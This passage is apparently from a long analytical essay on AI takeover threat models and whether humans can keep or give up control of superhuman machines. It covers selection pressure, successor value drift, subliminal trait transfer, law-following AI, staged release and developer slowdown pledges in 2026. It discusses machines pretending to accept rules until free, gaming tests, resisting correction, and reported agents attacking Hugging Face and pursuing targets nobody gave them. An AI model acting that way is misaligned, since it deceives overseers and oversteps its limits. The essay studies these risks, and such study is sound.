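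One reply is that people can keep influence without working. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions. Shareholders direct companies whose work they could not do themselves. People could own nearly everything when machines take over the work, and live on the returns. This is a serious answer as long as elections and ownership still have force, but that depends on others carrying out what voters and owners decide. If machines counted the votes, kept the share registers and staffed the police, pensioners and shareholders would have influence only while the machines followed their instructions.

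People might also use machines to protect themselves. If everyone had an AI adviser that served their interests, it could read every proposed law and warn its owner that a land tax would force them out of their home. Thousands of advisers could organise a campaign overnight. They would probably prevent the crudest mistakes, but they would help less against competition in which each person does what is best for them and everyone ends up worse off. An honest adviser might tell a factory owner to replace the last human managers because rivals had already done so, and the other owners' advisers would give the same advice. People would still need some way of agreeing to stop such competition, both within and between countries.

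Salib and Goldstein offer another reply when they discuss whether AIs should vote. Foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants cannot vote in most elections, yet governments still enforce their contracts and seldom tax them ruinously, because mistreating them would end a profitable relationship. By the same reasoning, people might keep their property after losing their political influence. But a foreign company has something to sell and can leave. People who lived entirely on rent would have nothing to withdraw, so a government would lose very little by taxing them heavily.

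Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without much help from their people. Some have used the money to buy off or suppress opposition. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, long after it had become a democracy, and put much of the income into a public fund that now in effect belongs to all its citizens. Gulf monarchies also share much of their wealth with their citizens, but have usually been less generous to the foreigners who do most of the work. Norway's case suggests that the institutions in place before the money arrives matter a great deal. In all these countries, however, the officials and soldiers are human, and rulers know that these people could turn against them.

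## Whether the rules would last

Norway's oil fund has lasted since 1990 because each new government has chosen to keep it. Rules protecting human property would likewise depend on each new generation of machines choosing to keep them. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests that AIs could alter their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so millions or billions of generations could pass in one human lifetime. Over that many generations, good rules could decay even if no machine ever tried to overthrow them.

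### Companies orphaned in space

Moravec described such a decay himself. In *The Age of Robots*, he expected high taxes on large and dangerous plants to push companies' research into space. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local material and sunlight to build a laboratory of almost any size, then send its designs back to Earth. He told Platt that these colonies should cause no trouble while their human-controlled parent companies ran them. But if a parent went out of business, its colony would carry on unsupervised and become what Moravec called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

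An orphaned division would become one of Moravec's Exes. It would still have its built-in laws, but Moravec expected them to matter less and less. Far from people and taxes, the division would rarely face a situation the laws covered. It would also keep redesigning itself, without human voters to direct the changes. A later redesign could leave out a clause about pensions, for example, without the clause ever being repealed.

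Moravec pictured the Exes forming an ecology. Some would defend territory near the planets or close to the Sun, and others would leave for the stars. Parasites, many of them former components of larger beings, would live off the rest. No Ex could foresee all the consequences of changing the basic principles in its constitution, so each would seldom change them. Small changes would still happen by accident, after long study, or when one Ex adopted part of another's constitution. Exes with more effective constitutions would slowly become more numerous, and some constitutions would work so badly that they died out. In time the constitutions would be "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

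He thought decency would do fairly well under this kind of selection. Former companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and former humans would probably stay humane, since a good reputation attracts partners. But Exes would benefit from honesty only in dealings with each other, and supporting pensioners on Earth would use resources and bring nothing in return. Selection could therefore preserve much of morality while removing the part that protects people.

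Moravec told Platt he expected the Exes to eventually turn all the material around them into machinery and use all the available sunlight. They would make their parts ever smaller to save matter for better brains, and compete mainly by outthinking one another. Their territory would spread until it reached the Earth, and he did not think humanity would last long after that. The planetary defence he had suggested in 1993 would probably not stop them, because he now expected machines in space, free to develop at their own pace, to quickly outstrip those on Earth. The taxes and rules that made the companies on Earth safe for people would also leave the companies too weak to defend people.

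Moravec expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", because people would not understand what had happened to them, and he refused to call it a demise. He said robots would continue humanity as children continue their parents, and would keep many human priorities because people had written their first programs. They would also be curious about their ancestors, as people are about the origin of life. With enough computing power, they could reconstruct human civilisation down to the last atom using very few of their resources. Moravec thought robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were.

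This consolation fits poorly with Moravec's own account of the constitutions. Children resemble their parents because nobody redesigns them, but Exes constantly redesign themselves, and competition among them would not especially favour an interest in their ancestors. The promise of resurrection also depends on his view that a person can survive having every part replaced, so that an exact enough reconstruction might count as the same person. Someone who thinks the reconstruction would be a different person with the same memories has little reason to share his optimism.

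### A small advantage over many generations

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) compared agents that put everything into growth with agents that spend some of their resources on things they enjoy for their own sake, such as friendship, art or games. He argued that if both kinds can copy themselves freely, the growth-seekers will come to dominate even if they start as a small minority. In one of his scenarios, minds running on computers hire specialist programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions about their own lives, because minds that do everything themselves fall behind. The resulting world could be immensely rich but contain no conscious beings.

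The argument applies equally to machines that spend something on protecting people. Suppose 99 per cent of the machines' resources belong to protectors and 1 per cent to a faction that spends nothing on people and therefore grows 2 per cent faster in each period. The ratio of the faction's resources to the protectors' starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.02 every period. The two sides are equal after *n* periods, where

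1.02ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232

This takes more than 193 years if a period is a year, but less than eight months if a period is a day. The change is easy to overlook at first, because the faction has less than 7 per cent of the total after 100 periods. After 464 periods it has 99 per cent.

The protectors need not become poorer while this happens. As Bostrom pointed out, one group can outcompete another by taking its resources or merely by growing faster, which leaves the slower group with a shrinking share of a growing total. Even people who want only enough food and space have reason to care about the protectors' share, because mutual policing works only if the law-abiding can defeat the rest. After 232 periods the protectors might be richer than ever but no longer strong enough to enforce the rules.

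Hendrycks argues that natural selection will work on AIs as it does on animals. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, he says selection occurs when individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs seem likely to meet all three conditions, since companies already adapt models to different uses and build new ones from old ones. He compares an AI told not to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it can do so when this is useful and safe, so it will do better on average. An AI that its owners can easily switch off is also less likely to survive than one they depend on.

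Hendrycks calls the successful AIs selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whatever they intend. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lions don't need to understand reproduction to do this. Similarly, AIs could come to harm people without wanting to, if the versions that harmed people spread faster.

Hendrycks's conditions establish that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. Wolves met the same conditions, since they differed from one another, resembled their parents and bred at different rates, and thousands of years of living with people turned some of them into dogs. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, helpful ones have an advantage, though he notes that merely seeming helpful may work just as well. Once people no longer decide, the outcome depends on what other machines reward and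 punish.

### Taxing the advantage away

Bostrom proposed to change which kinds of agent do best. Taxes and subsidies could make growth at any price less profitable, while leaving useful but single-minded agents free to work. In the example above, suppose the protectors take a fraction *t* of the faction's resources in each period. The faction's advantage disappears when 1.02 × (1 − *t*) = 1, which makes *t* about 1.96 per cent. The faction's share of all resources then develops as follows:

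| Periods | No levy | Levy of 1% | Levy of 1.96% | Levy of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 6.8% | 2.6% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 232 | 50% | 8.8% | 1% | 0.09% |
| 464 | 99% | 48% | 1% | 0.01% |

A levy slightly above the minimum needed makes the faction shrink, so the levy can be quite mild as long as the protectors maintain it. A levy slightly below that minimum only delays the takeover.

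The protectors also have to find the machines that owe it. If the faction hides, they can penalise its members only when they catch them. Suppose they catch each member with probability *c* in a given period and take a fraction *f* of what it has. On average, the penalty cancels the advantage when *c* × *f* is 1.96 per cent. If they catch one member in twenty, they need to take about 39 per cent of its resources. If they catch only one in a hundred, they could take everything it has and the faction would still grow about 1 per cent faster than the protectors.

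Enforcement also has to apply everywhere. Suppose one group of machines pays for protecting people and policing its members, and so grows half a per cent more slowly each period than an equally large rival group that does neither. The rival will be twice as large after 139 periods and ten times as large after 462. Bostrom concluded that selection would reappear among the groups, and that only a singleton could control it. He allowed that a stable alliance or a self-enforcing moral code could count as one. Machines that police one another could therefore compete in many ways, but all would have to live under the same levy. It would have to cover Moravec's Exes, which are outside Earth's laws and grow faster than anyone else.

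Bostrom thought such an alliance might even come out of a war. Advanced minds might be able to scan one another and commit themselves permanently to one side. Coalitions would bargain for members, and some agents that were poor at growth might join the winning side on good terms. They would then stay safe, because nobody could change sides. People could hope for a similar bargain if they made it while they still had something to offer. Bostrom preferred to reach the same result without the war, which would be destructive and risky.

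Hendrycks proposes something similar, which he calls an AI Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. AIs, with help from humans, would band together against any AI that tried to dominate or exploit the rest, as people in small societies have ganged up on bullies. He wants developers to prepare the technical means for this cooperation early. The designers of the internet left security until later, and decades of repairs have not made up for it. Hendrycks accepts that his Leviathan would fail against an agent stronger than all the others combined. Moravec's police clause has the same weakness.

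Even a strong Leviathan might overlook the faction in the example. The faction's members may have attacked or cheated nobody, and may have spent nothing on people only because no rule required it. To stop the slow takeover, the machines would have to tax conduct that harmed no one directly, perhaps for centuries, even though each machine would be a little richer if it stopped collecting the tax.

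### Copying aims exactly

Unlike animals, machines might be able to prevent mutations altogether. Bostrom noted that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, and that designers could encrypt a machine's plans so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of producing a new variety. A machine could also compare each copy with the original before switching it on. If every machine did this, and none started out with the wrong aims, selection would have almost no variation to act on.

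Rules would be hard to preserve because machines will want successors better than themselves. New abilities, new combinations of parts and ordinary learning can all change what a machine does in ways its designers did not predict. Yudkowsky's objection to irrevocable codes also applies, since a rule protecting humans changes its effect whenever the machine changes its idea of what counts as human. Bostrom thought a society might have to ban experiments and improvements entirely to rule out all such surprises, and he did not want to live in that "fossilized world".

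He suggested several safeguards that stop short of this. A machine could give others it trusts the power to undo its changes if they judged that its earlier self would have disapproved. It could also copy itself before an upgrade and appoint the copy as overseer. Machines sent to settle distant regions could have a basic desire to obey the common law and to build only successors that share this desire, and the checks on each new generation could become stricter as technology improved.

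Stricter checks would make the rules last much longer. If each generation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the desire, the chance that it survives falls to a half after 693 generations, or about 42 minutes at a thousand generations an hour. But if the risk starts at one in a thousand and halves with every generation, the total risk over all future generations is only about one in five hundred. Rules could therefore last almost indefinitely if machines' ability to check their successors improved faster than the successors became harder to check.

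No one knows whether the rules would last. A predecessor judging a much cleverer successor would face some of the same difficulties as a human judging a superintelligence, though the gap between neighbouring generations might be much smaller. Hendrycks adds that even an honest successor could mislead its examiners if it were wrong about itself, and cites a survey in which 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. A successor that sincerely believed its plans were good for people would pass any test that relied on its own reports, even if it was mistaken.

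Distance makes correction harder. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk given in December 2025 and published the following month, Millidge considers a machine that wants to settle Alpha Centauri. The star is more than four light years away, so settlers would wait nearly nine years for an answer to a question and would have to make their own decisions. Millidge thinks a machine that expected its settlers to drift too far from its values would have no reason to send them. Machines could then spread only as far as their ability to build faithful successors allowed. This limit would help people only if machines that care little about their successors' values did not spread first.

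### What models pass on today

Experiments on current models suggest that traits can pass from one model to another in ways that are hard to inspect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write only lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

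The hidden trait passed from one model to the other when both came from the same base model, and generally did not otherwise. In a society of varied machines, such a trait would therefore probably stay within one family. But a machine that checked its successors by reading their training material could miss the trait, because the lists of numbers that carried it looked harmless. A liking for people could also pass on this way, so traits inherited like this would be hard to control but not necessarily hostile.

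A model's behaviour can also drift over a long run. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model with no particular task. Nearly all of them turned to consciousness and the models' own existence, and many went on to expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes. In some other tests, where the model had a definite task or role, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the same state within fifty turns. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. The drift was harmless and affected only the conversation, since talking does not change the numbers inside a model. But it shows that machines can influence one another in a direction nobody chose. Separate groups of machines could not correct such a drift by comparing themselves with one another, because they would all drift in much the same direction.

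Rauno Arike and colleagues tested agents more directly in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave each agent a goal, then exposed it to competing goals during a long task. Every model drifted somewhat, but the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Models have improved since then, and these agents did not have to design a successor. The results suggest that some machines keep to their goals much better than others and that designers can improve this, as the argument for exact copying requires.

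### Growing first and helping later

Even protectors whose values never drifted would lose the race in the earlier example if protecting people slowed them down. Carl Shulman answered this kind of argument in a 2012 essay on spreading happiness to the stars. An agent that cares about others can see that it will do more good with more resources, so it can grow as fast as a purely selfish agent and start spending later. If the protectors waited to spend resources on people, the faction would lose its 2 per cent advantage.

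People cannot wait to eat, however, so protectors would have to spend something from the beginning. How much this slows their growth depends on whether the cost rises with their wealth. Suppose every machine's wealth grows by 10 per cent a period, and protecting people costs a fixed amount each period, equal to 2 per cent of the protectors' starting wealth. The protectors could set aside a fifth of their wealth at the start and cover the cost for ever from its growth. The remaining four fifths would grow as fast as the faction's wealth, so the faction's share would rise from 1 per cent and level off at about 1.25 per cent.

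This seems the strongest reply to the selection argument, since the Earth is small and a machine economy in space could become very large. But it fails if growth is slow. At 1 per cent growth, the protectors would need twice their wealth to cover the same bill. It also fails if the bill rises as the machines get richer. If machines bid up the rent of farmland and the protectors pay it on people's behalf, protection takes a steady share of the protectors' wealth, and the faction again needs only a few hundred periods.

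A machine that postpones kindness for a thousand generations has to keep that intention the whole time without acting on it, and may lose it. Until it acts, it behaves the same as a machine that never meant to be kind, so other machines would have trouble noticing if the intention disappeared.

### What competition tends to favour

Millidge has argued on both sides of the question. In his January 2026 essay on worlds with many AIs, he worried that competition would make AIs less friendly to people or let less friendly ones win, because an AI that spends part of its effort on people launches fewer ships to settle space. He thought AIs might drift even without competition, as they learned from one another and revised their opinions. If the drift were random, it would almost always lead away from what people want.

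In his talk, Millidge doubts that competition strips away everything but the urge to spread. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet the sea contains a huge variety of them. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which keeps it from taking over. Humans also evolved under harsh competition, and they developed friendship, curiosity and love. Groups that cooperate usually beat individuals who don't, so Millidge thinks many human values are rules of thumb for cooperation. Anger at cheats, for example, makes people punish them. Machines under similar pressure might arrive at similar values, just as unrelated animals evolved eyes separately.

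Millidge's view of random change also differs from the idea that easy conditions let good values flourish. He argues that when competition weakens, most random changes away from what works are bad, and creatures end up with odd habits they would not endorse themselves. On this view, a society of machines that ended all competition to protect its rules might still lose them.

Millidge lists the conditions under which competition produces cooperative values. The agents must have roughly equal power and be able to gain from dealing with one another. They need to communicate well, remember who cheated and have ways to stop cheats. They must also be unable to calculate everything, because a mind that could work out in each case whether stealing would benefit it would not need a rule against it. Millidge admits that AIs may not meet all of these conditions. Some may become far stronger than others,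 or merge so thoroughly that they no longer count as separate agents.

The condition of equal power is a problem for people. If Millidge is right, machines of similar strength may well learn to be fair to one another, but people would not be their equals. Hume thought the strong owed gentleness to creatures too weak to resist, but competition gives little reason to expect even that. People who are kind to their neighbours have often farmed animals cruelly, though many people also keep pets and protect whales. A habit of kindness can extend to those who cannot repay it, but whether machines would extend it to people might depend on how much the machines had to give up.

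A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* argued that human values are largely arbitrary. Evolution could have made sociable, tool-using creatures with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's, and those instincts might also sustain cooperation. A society of machines could therefore be thoroughly cooperative and still want things that people find repellent.

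Bostrom had also questioned how much the human example proves. Even if evolution almost never produced minds like ours, any creature able to ask how often this happens would live where it had happened. Our existence shows that competition can produce values like ours, but it tells us little about how often it does. Millidge's own advice, which leaves less to chance, is to build as many well-disposed AIs as possible at the start, with values that overlap even if they are not identical, so that the majority has the strength and the motive to stop the rest.

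### Hanson on descendants

Robin Hanson accepts that values drift, and thinks this has little to do with machines. He argues that descendants always come to differ from their ancestors. Most people's views on religion, sex and authority would have shocked their ancestors of a few centuries ago, and human descendants who could redesign their bodies and minds would in time become as strange as any AI. He therefore sees AIs as another kind of descendant. He thinks only a world government that suppressed change everywhere could stop values drifting, and he fears such a government more than the drift.

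In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), Hanson argues that human culture may already be drifting into trouble. The world's cultures have become fewer and more alike, they change faster than they used to, and famine and conquest eliminate fewer of the unsuccessful ones. Customs that do harm in the long run can therefore spread, and he offers falling birth rates as an example.

Hanson's comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands that the future share our values for ever, since human control would not achieve that either. But people can accept descendants with strange values and still object to being killed by them. To protect people alive at the time, the rules that safeguard human life need to last only about a century. Even that is demanding if machine generations are short. At one new generation a day, there would be about 36,500 in a century. For the protection to have a 99 per cent chance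 of surviving them all, the risk of losing it in any one generation would have to be less than about one in 3.6 million.

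## Giving up control compared with keeping it

Lasting human control would face the same accumulating risk, because people would have to keep the power to correct machines through every new generation. Coexistence without control and its alternatives can all fail, so a fair comparison would judge each on peace among the machines, safety for humans, and durability.

### Sutton's case for letting go

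Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from the results of their own actions. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he argues that the politics of AI resembles the politics of people. In both cases he would avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation, in which parties with different goals deal with one another because each gains.

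In a talk in Canada, Sutton counted letters asking for a pause, limits on computing power, and even efforts to align AI with people's goals as centralised control, BetaKit reported in *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He found the arguments for these "eerily similar" to arguments for controlling what people say and whom they trade with. He told an audience in Singapore that such control would hold back cooperation, "the source of all that is good in the world", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He has also conceded that humans are often bad at cooperating.

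In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argues that succession to machines, or to people augmented by machines, is inevitable. He reasons that humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power. He would like people to accept succession and take pride in it, as parents do in their children.

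States have sometimes given up a dangerous practice without a world government. For example, they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the last such test was China's, in 1980. Even if machines were certain to succeed humans one day, people would have good reason to care whether it happened in ten years or two hundred, and on what terms.

The parallel with human politics is the stronger part of the argument. A central planner knows less about what millions of people want than they do themselves, and power over others attracts those who will abuse it. Both points carry over to AI. But societies can leave people free partly because no individual can overpower the rest, and because courts and police deal with those who try. Sutton's cooperation could keep the peace among machines only if the same two conditions held for them. It would not protect people who had nothing to offer.

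### Minds built to enjoy serving

Control could be wrong even if it worked. Moravec thought people could keep superior minds in bondage without guilt, because designers could make the machines enjoy their role. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends a similar view in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). He sees no obvious wrong in letting a robot do the housework if it truly wants to.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, also philosophers, disagree. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they imagine a conscious machine built to want, above all, to dive into the Sun and die collecting scientific data. They think its makers would have wronged it even though it would go gladly, because a mind that deserves as much consideration as a human should be able to see that its own life matters. They also think such a mind should have room to arrive at values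 its designers didn't choose.

This objection applies only to machines with experiences or interests of their own, and nobody knows whether advanced machines would have them. It also counts against some ways of giving up control. Moravec's police clause would make companies just as willing to die for the law if people had given up their votes and their access to the software. If the wrong lies in choosing what another mind will want, releasing the mind afterwards doesn't undo it. The objection has less force against Brin's rivals, who behave because others are watching.

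Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice would also make machines harder to control, since a mind that is free to reconsider its purpose may stop accepting correction. If people waited to build such minds until they understood them better, they could avoid both wronging them and endangering themselves.

### Control by whom

Human control of machines may mean control by a few humans. The people who carry out a ruler's orders sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call machines that would obey such an order "AI henchmen" and expect a government staffed by them to be much more prone to tyranny.

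Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, worries in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a handful of people with powerful computers may soon be able to do work that once took thousands of experts. *Introducing Intelligence Age*, by Dean Ball, describes a team OpenAI has since set up to ask how a free society should protect individual rights as AI changes it.

These are good reasons to distribute control widely, but weaker reasons to give it up. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) rejects both rule by AI and rule by a small unelected group, even if people were materially well off under either. The post is also wary of remedies that hand more control to a "good" AI. Someone who fears a dictator with obedient machines gains nothing if a machine that nobody can remove rules instead. They need machines that will refuse some orders but still accept correction,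 which are harder to design than machines that simply obey.

### Closing the gates

The most direct alternative is not to build the machines. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to bar systems that match or exceed the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. Systems that lack one of these properties would still be allowed. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chemist is very intelligent but narrow, so Aguirre would count it as a tool.

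He would enforce this by regulating computing power. Developers would have to report how much computing they use to train and run each system, and governments would cap both amounts. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so the limits could be built into the chips, much as security features are built into phones. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, and developers of safer systems would be exempt from that liability.

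If a cap on computing power prevented anyone from building superior machines, nobody would have to keep those machines at peace or shelter people from them. But the cap would have to hold in every country for as long as anyone could build the machines, and it would have to keep falling. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a cap that only just prevented a dangerous system today would have to be about a thousand times lower in ten years. Before long it would restrict ordinary computers. Aguirre thinks only political will is missing, and he hopes it will come once people realise what is happening.

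Precedents for voluntary restraint are mixed. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on limits for early genetic engineering, and the limits largely held. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals seldom do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

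### One ruler, or no separate humans

Other critics of mutual policing accept superhuman machines but would prefer a single well-intentioned one. Bostrom has long argued that a singleton could end arms races and stop competition from eroding values. In 2004 Yudkowsky described a possible goal for such a machine, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He now thinks nobody is close to being able to build a machine with that goal, and he campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI instead.

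A benevolent singleton would be the most peaceful and durable arrangement, because it would have no rivals to fight and could suppress change. But protecting humans would depend entirely on getting one set of goals right. Whether that is worse than relying on many machines depends on how reliably designers can make machines benevolent. Suppose each machine independently has an 80 per cent chance of being benevolent, and people are safe among nine equal machines if at least five are. People would then have an 80 per cent chance of being safe under a single ruler and a 98 per cent chance among the nine machines. If each machine's chance is only 40 per cent, the single ruler is safer, at 40 per cent compared with 27. If all nine are copies, they are good or bad together, so the chance of safety is the same as with one.

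Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects that only a handful of superintelligent systems will control the armies, the economy and the information people see, so he wants democratic processes to decide their values. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, reports that he puts the chance of such a future, made possible by international agreements, at roughly 25 to 30 per cent. He expects the default path to end in human extinction.

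Ray Kurzweil thinks people should become the machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he expects people to connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. This is the option More preferred to Moravec's exile rule. The main difficulty is that, after a millionfold increase, nearly all of a person's thinking would take place in the added part, so the problem of whether machines have human aims would arise again within each person. People would also probably meet superhuman machines long before they could join them. Surgeons have given a small number of paralysed people implants that let them move a cursor by thought, while AI systems improve every few months and need no operation.

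### Machines that obey human law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more modest form of control. Their law-following AI would be loyal to its owner only within the law, and would refuse illegal orders. Moravec also wanted the law built into machines, but he pictured engineers translating it into numerical weights. Current models can read statutes, search for recent cases and reason about them with some reliability, so nobody would have to convert the law into code, and a machine could follow amendments as legislatures passed them. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on the machines. They think this matters most in government, where legal immunity often protects officials from being sued.

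A machine that obeyed the law would refuse to commit crimes for its owner, which partly answers the objection that keeping control of machines puts power in few hands. Its obedience would also help keep peace among machines, since the law already forbids them to rob or sabotage one another's owners.

Laws written for people may still fit machines badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that acts that are harmless when one person does them may do great harm when billions of fast agents do, and gives the example of agents learning to get round the rules against manipulating financial markets. Many crimes also depend on intent, and it is unclear what that would mean for a machine. A critique, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), adds that unless developers can detect a machine that is strategically pretending to obey the law, they will end up rewarding the appearance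 of lawfulness. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the law will fix itself in time.

The larger difficulty is that a law-following machine is only as good as the lawmakers. It would have enforced the ruinous land tax in the earlier example. It would also enforce the laws of a legislature controlled by a dictator, or of one elected by voters whose beliefs machines had gradually shaped. Law-following AI therefore needs people to keep control of their own politics. While they do, it may be the most practical of these proposals, because legislators can require it now and improve it as failures are found.

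### A handover that people cannot take back

Each of these alternatives lets people change their minds, except the single ruler and, in practice, merging. Coexistence without control doesn't let them either. People could not try it for ten years and then withdraw, because they could not take control back once machines stopped accepting correction. Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day choose to build more "sovereign" systems, but calls this an irreversible decision that humanity as a whole should make deliberately.

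If machines made promises to humans in return for their freedom, those promises would be hard to enforce. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own system and way of life for fifty years after the handover in 1997. Britain declared in 2021 that China was breaking the agreement, and China denied it. No court had the power to hear the dispute. Britain could do little except offer many of the residents a new home, and humans who had given up control of machines would have nobody to offer them one.

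Waiting is also risky. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that machines would treat people well after release, so handing over now carries a 20 per cent risk of permanent disaster. Suppose too that keeping control carries a 1 per cent risk each year of an equally bad disaster, caused by an accident, a rebellion or a tyrant. Ten more years of control would then carry a risk of about 9.6 per cent. If people learned in that time to recognise and hold back every dangerous machine, the total risk would be about half that of handing over now. If they learned nothing and then handed over anyway, the total risk would be about 28 per cent. Waiting is safer only if people learn to detect and hold back more than about 42 per cent of the dangerous cases in those ten years.

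The yearly risk of keeping control matters just as much. If it is above about 2.2 per cent, ten years of control are more dangerous than an immediate release, whatever people learn in that time. People who expect control to end in tyranny will therefore want to give it up sooner than people who expect it to be merely clumsy. But keeping control is the easier choice to reverse, since people who keep it this year can still give it up next year.

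### Letting go in stages

Defenders of coexistence can reply that nobody has to let go all at once. People could hand over powers one at a time and stop if something went wrong. It is a sensible reply, and each stage would teach something different:

| Stage | What people keep | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Machines inspect one another, and people decide the penalties | Everything | How many planted breaches the machines catch, and how often they accuse the innocent |
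| Machines police one market or region on their own | The power to take it back | Whether they collude, and whether they act on harm that falls only on people |
| Machines police the whole economy and design their successors | A last-resort power to shut them down or change them | Whether the rules survive redesign, and whether people could still live without the machines |
| People give up the last-resort power | Nothing | How machines treat people who can no longer hurt them |

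The early stages would be inexpensive and very informative. Investigators could plant a thousand breaches to measure the detection and false-accusation rates on which the deterrent depends. Nobody has done this at scale, and starting would not require giving up any control.

The last stage matters most, and the earlier ones may reveal little about how the machines will behave in it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the machines are only pretending to accept the rules until they are free. Perfect pretenders would pass every earlier stage, just as honest machines would, so after three flawless stages the chance would still be 10 per cent. If pretenders had a 50 per cent chance of giving themselves away at each stage, three flawless stages would cut the chance to about 1.4 per cent. Staging is therefore only as useful as people's ability to make pretenders give themselves away before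 the last stage.

One way to do that is to stage a false release, in which the machines believe that nobody can stop them any more. This would work only if they couldn't tell it was staged. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put enormous effort into working out how a scoring system would judge them, which suggests that much cleverer ones would look hard for signs of a test. Regular false releases would also teach honest machines to distrust people, giving them good reason to doubt a real release.

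Control could also disappear before the official last stage if, as Joy feared, people could no longer survive switching the machines off. People could guard against this with shutdown drills, as hospitals do with their emergency generators. A region that could not manage for a month without its machines would already have given up control, even if it still had legal authority over them.

*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* allows that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and made more capable gradually, might in theory stay under control, but says this would require companies to almost completely reverse how they work now. The closest existing practice is a short delay. Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable,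 according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts as safety.

### Where developers stood in late 2026

Leaders of the big developers argued in public about how fast to develop AI, but generally assumed that people should stay in charge. On 6 September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a system to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until companies shared safety standards, and wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

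Six days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two developments had persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets nobody gave them. Agents at other companies, including Anthropic, had done the same in less serious incidents. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

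Amodei asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then for common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally for agreements with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is the earlier calculation's argument about waiting, and its strength depends on whether researchers would use the time well, as he expects.

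*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could hold back releases instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases does nothing about a machine that is dangerous inside the laboratory. Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI.

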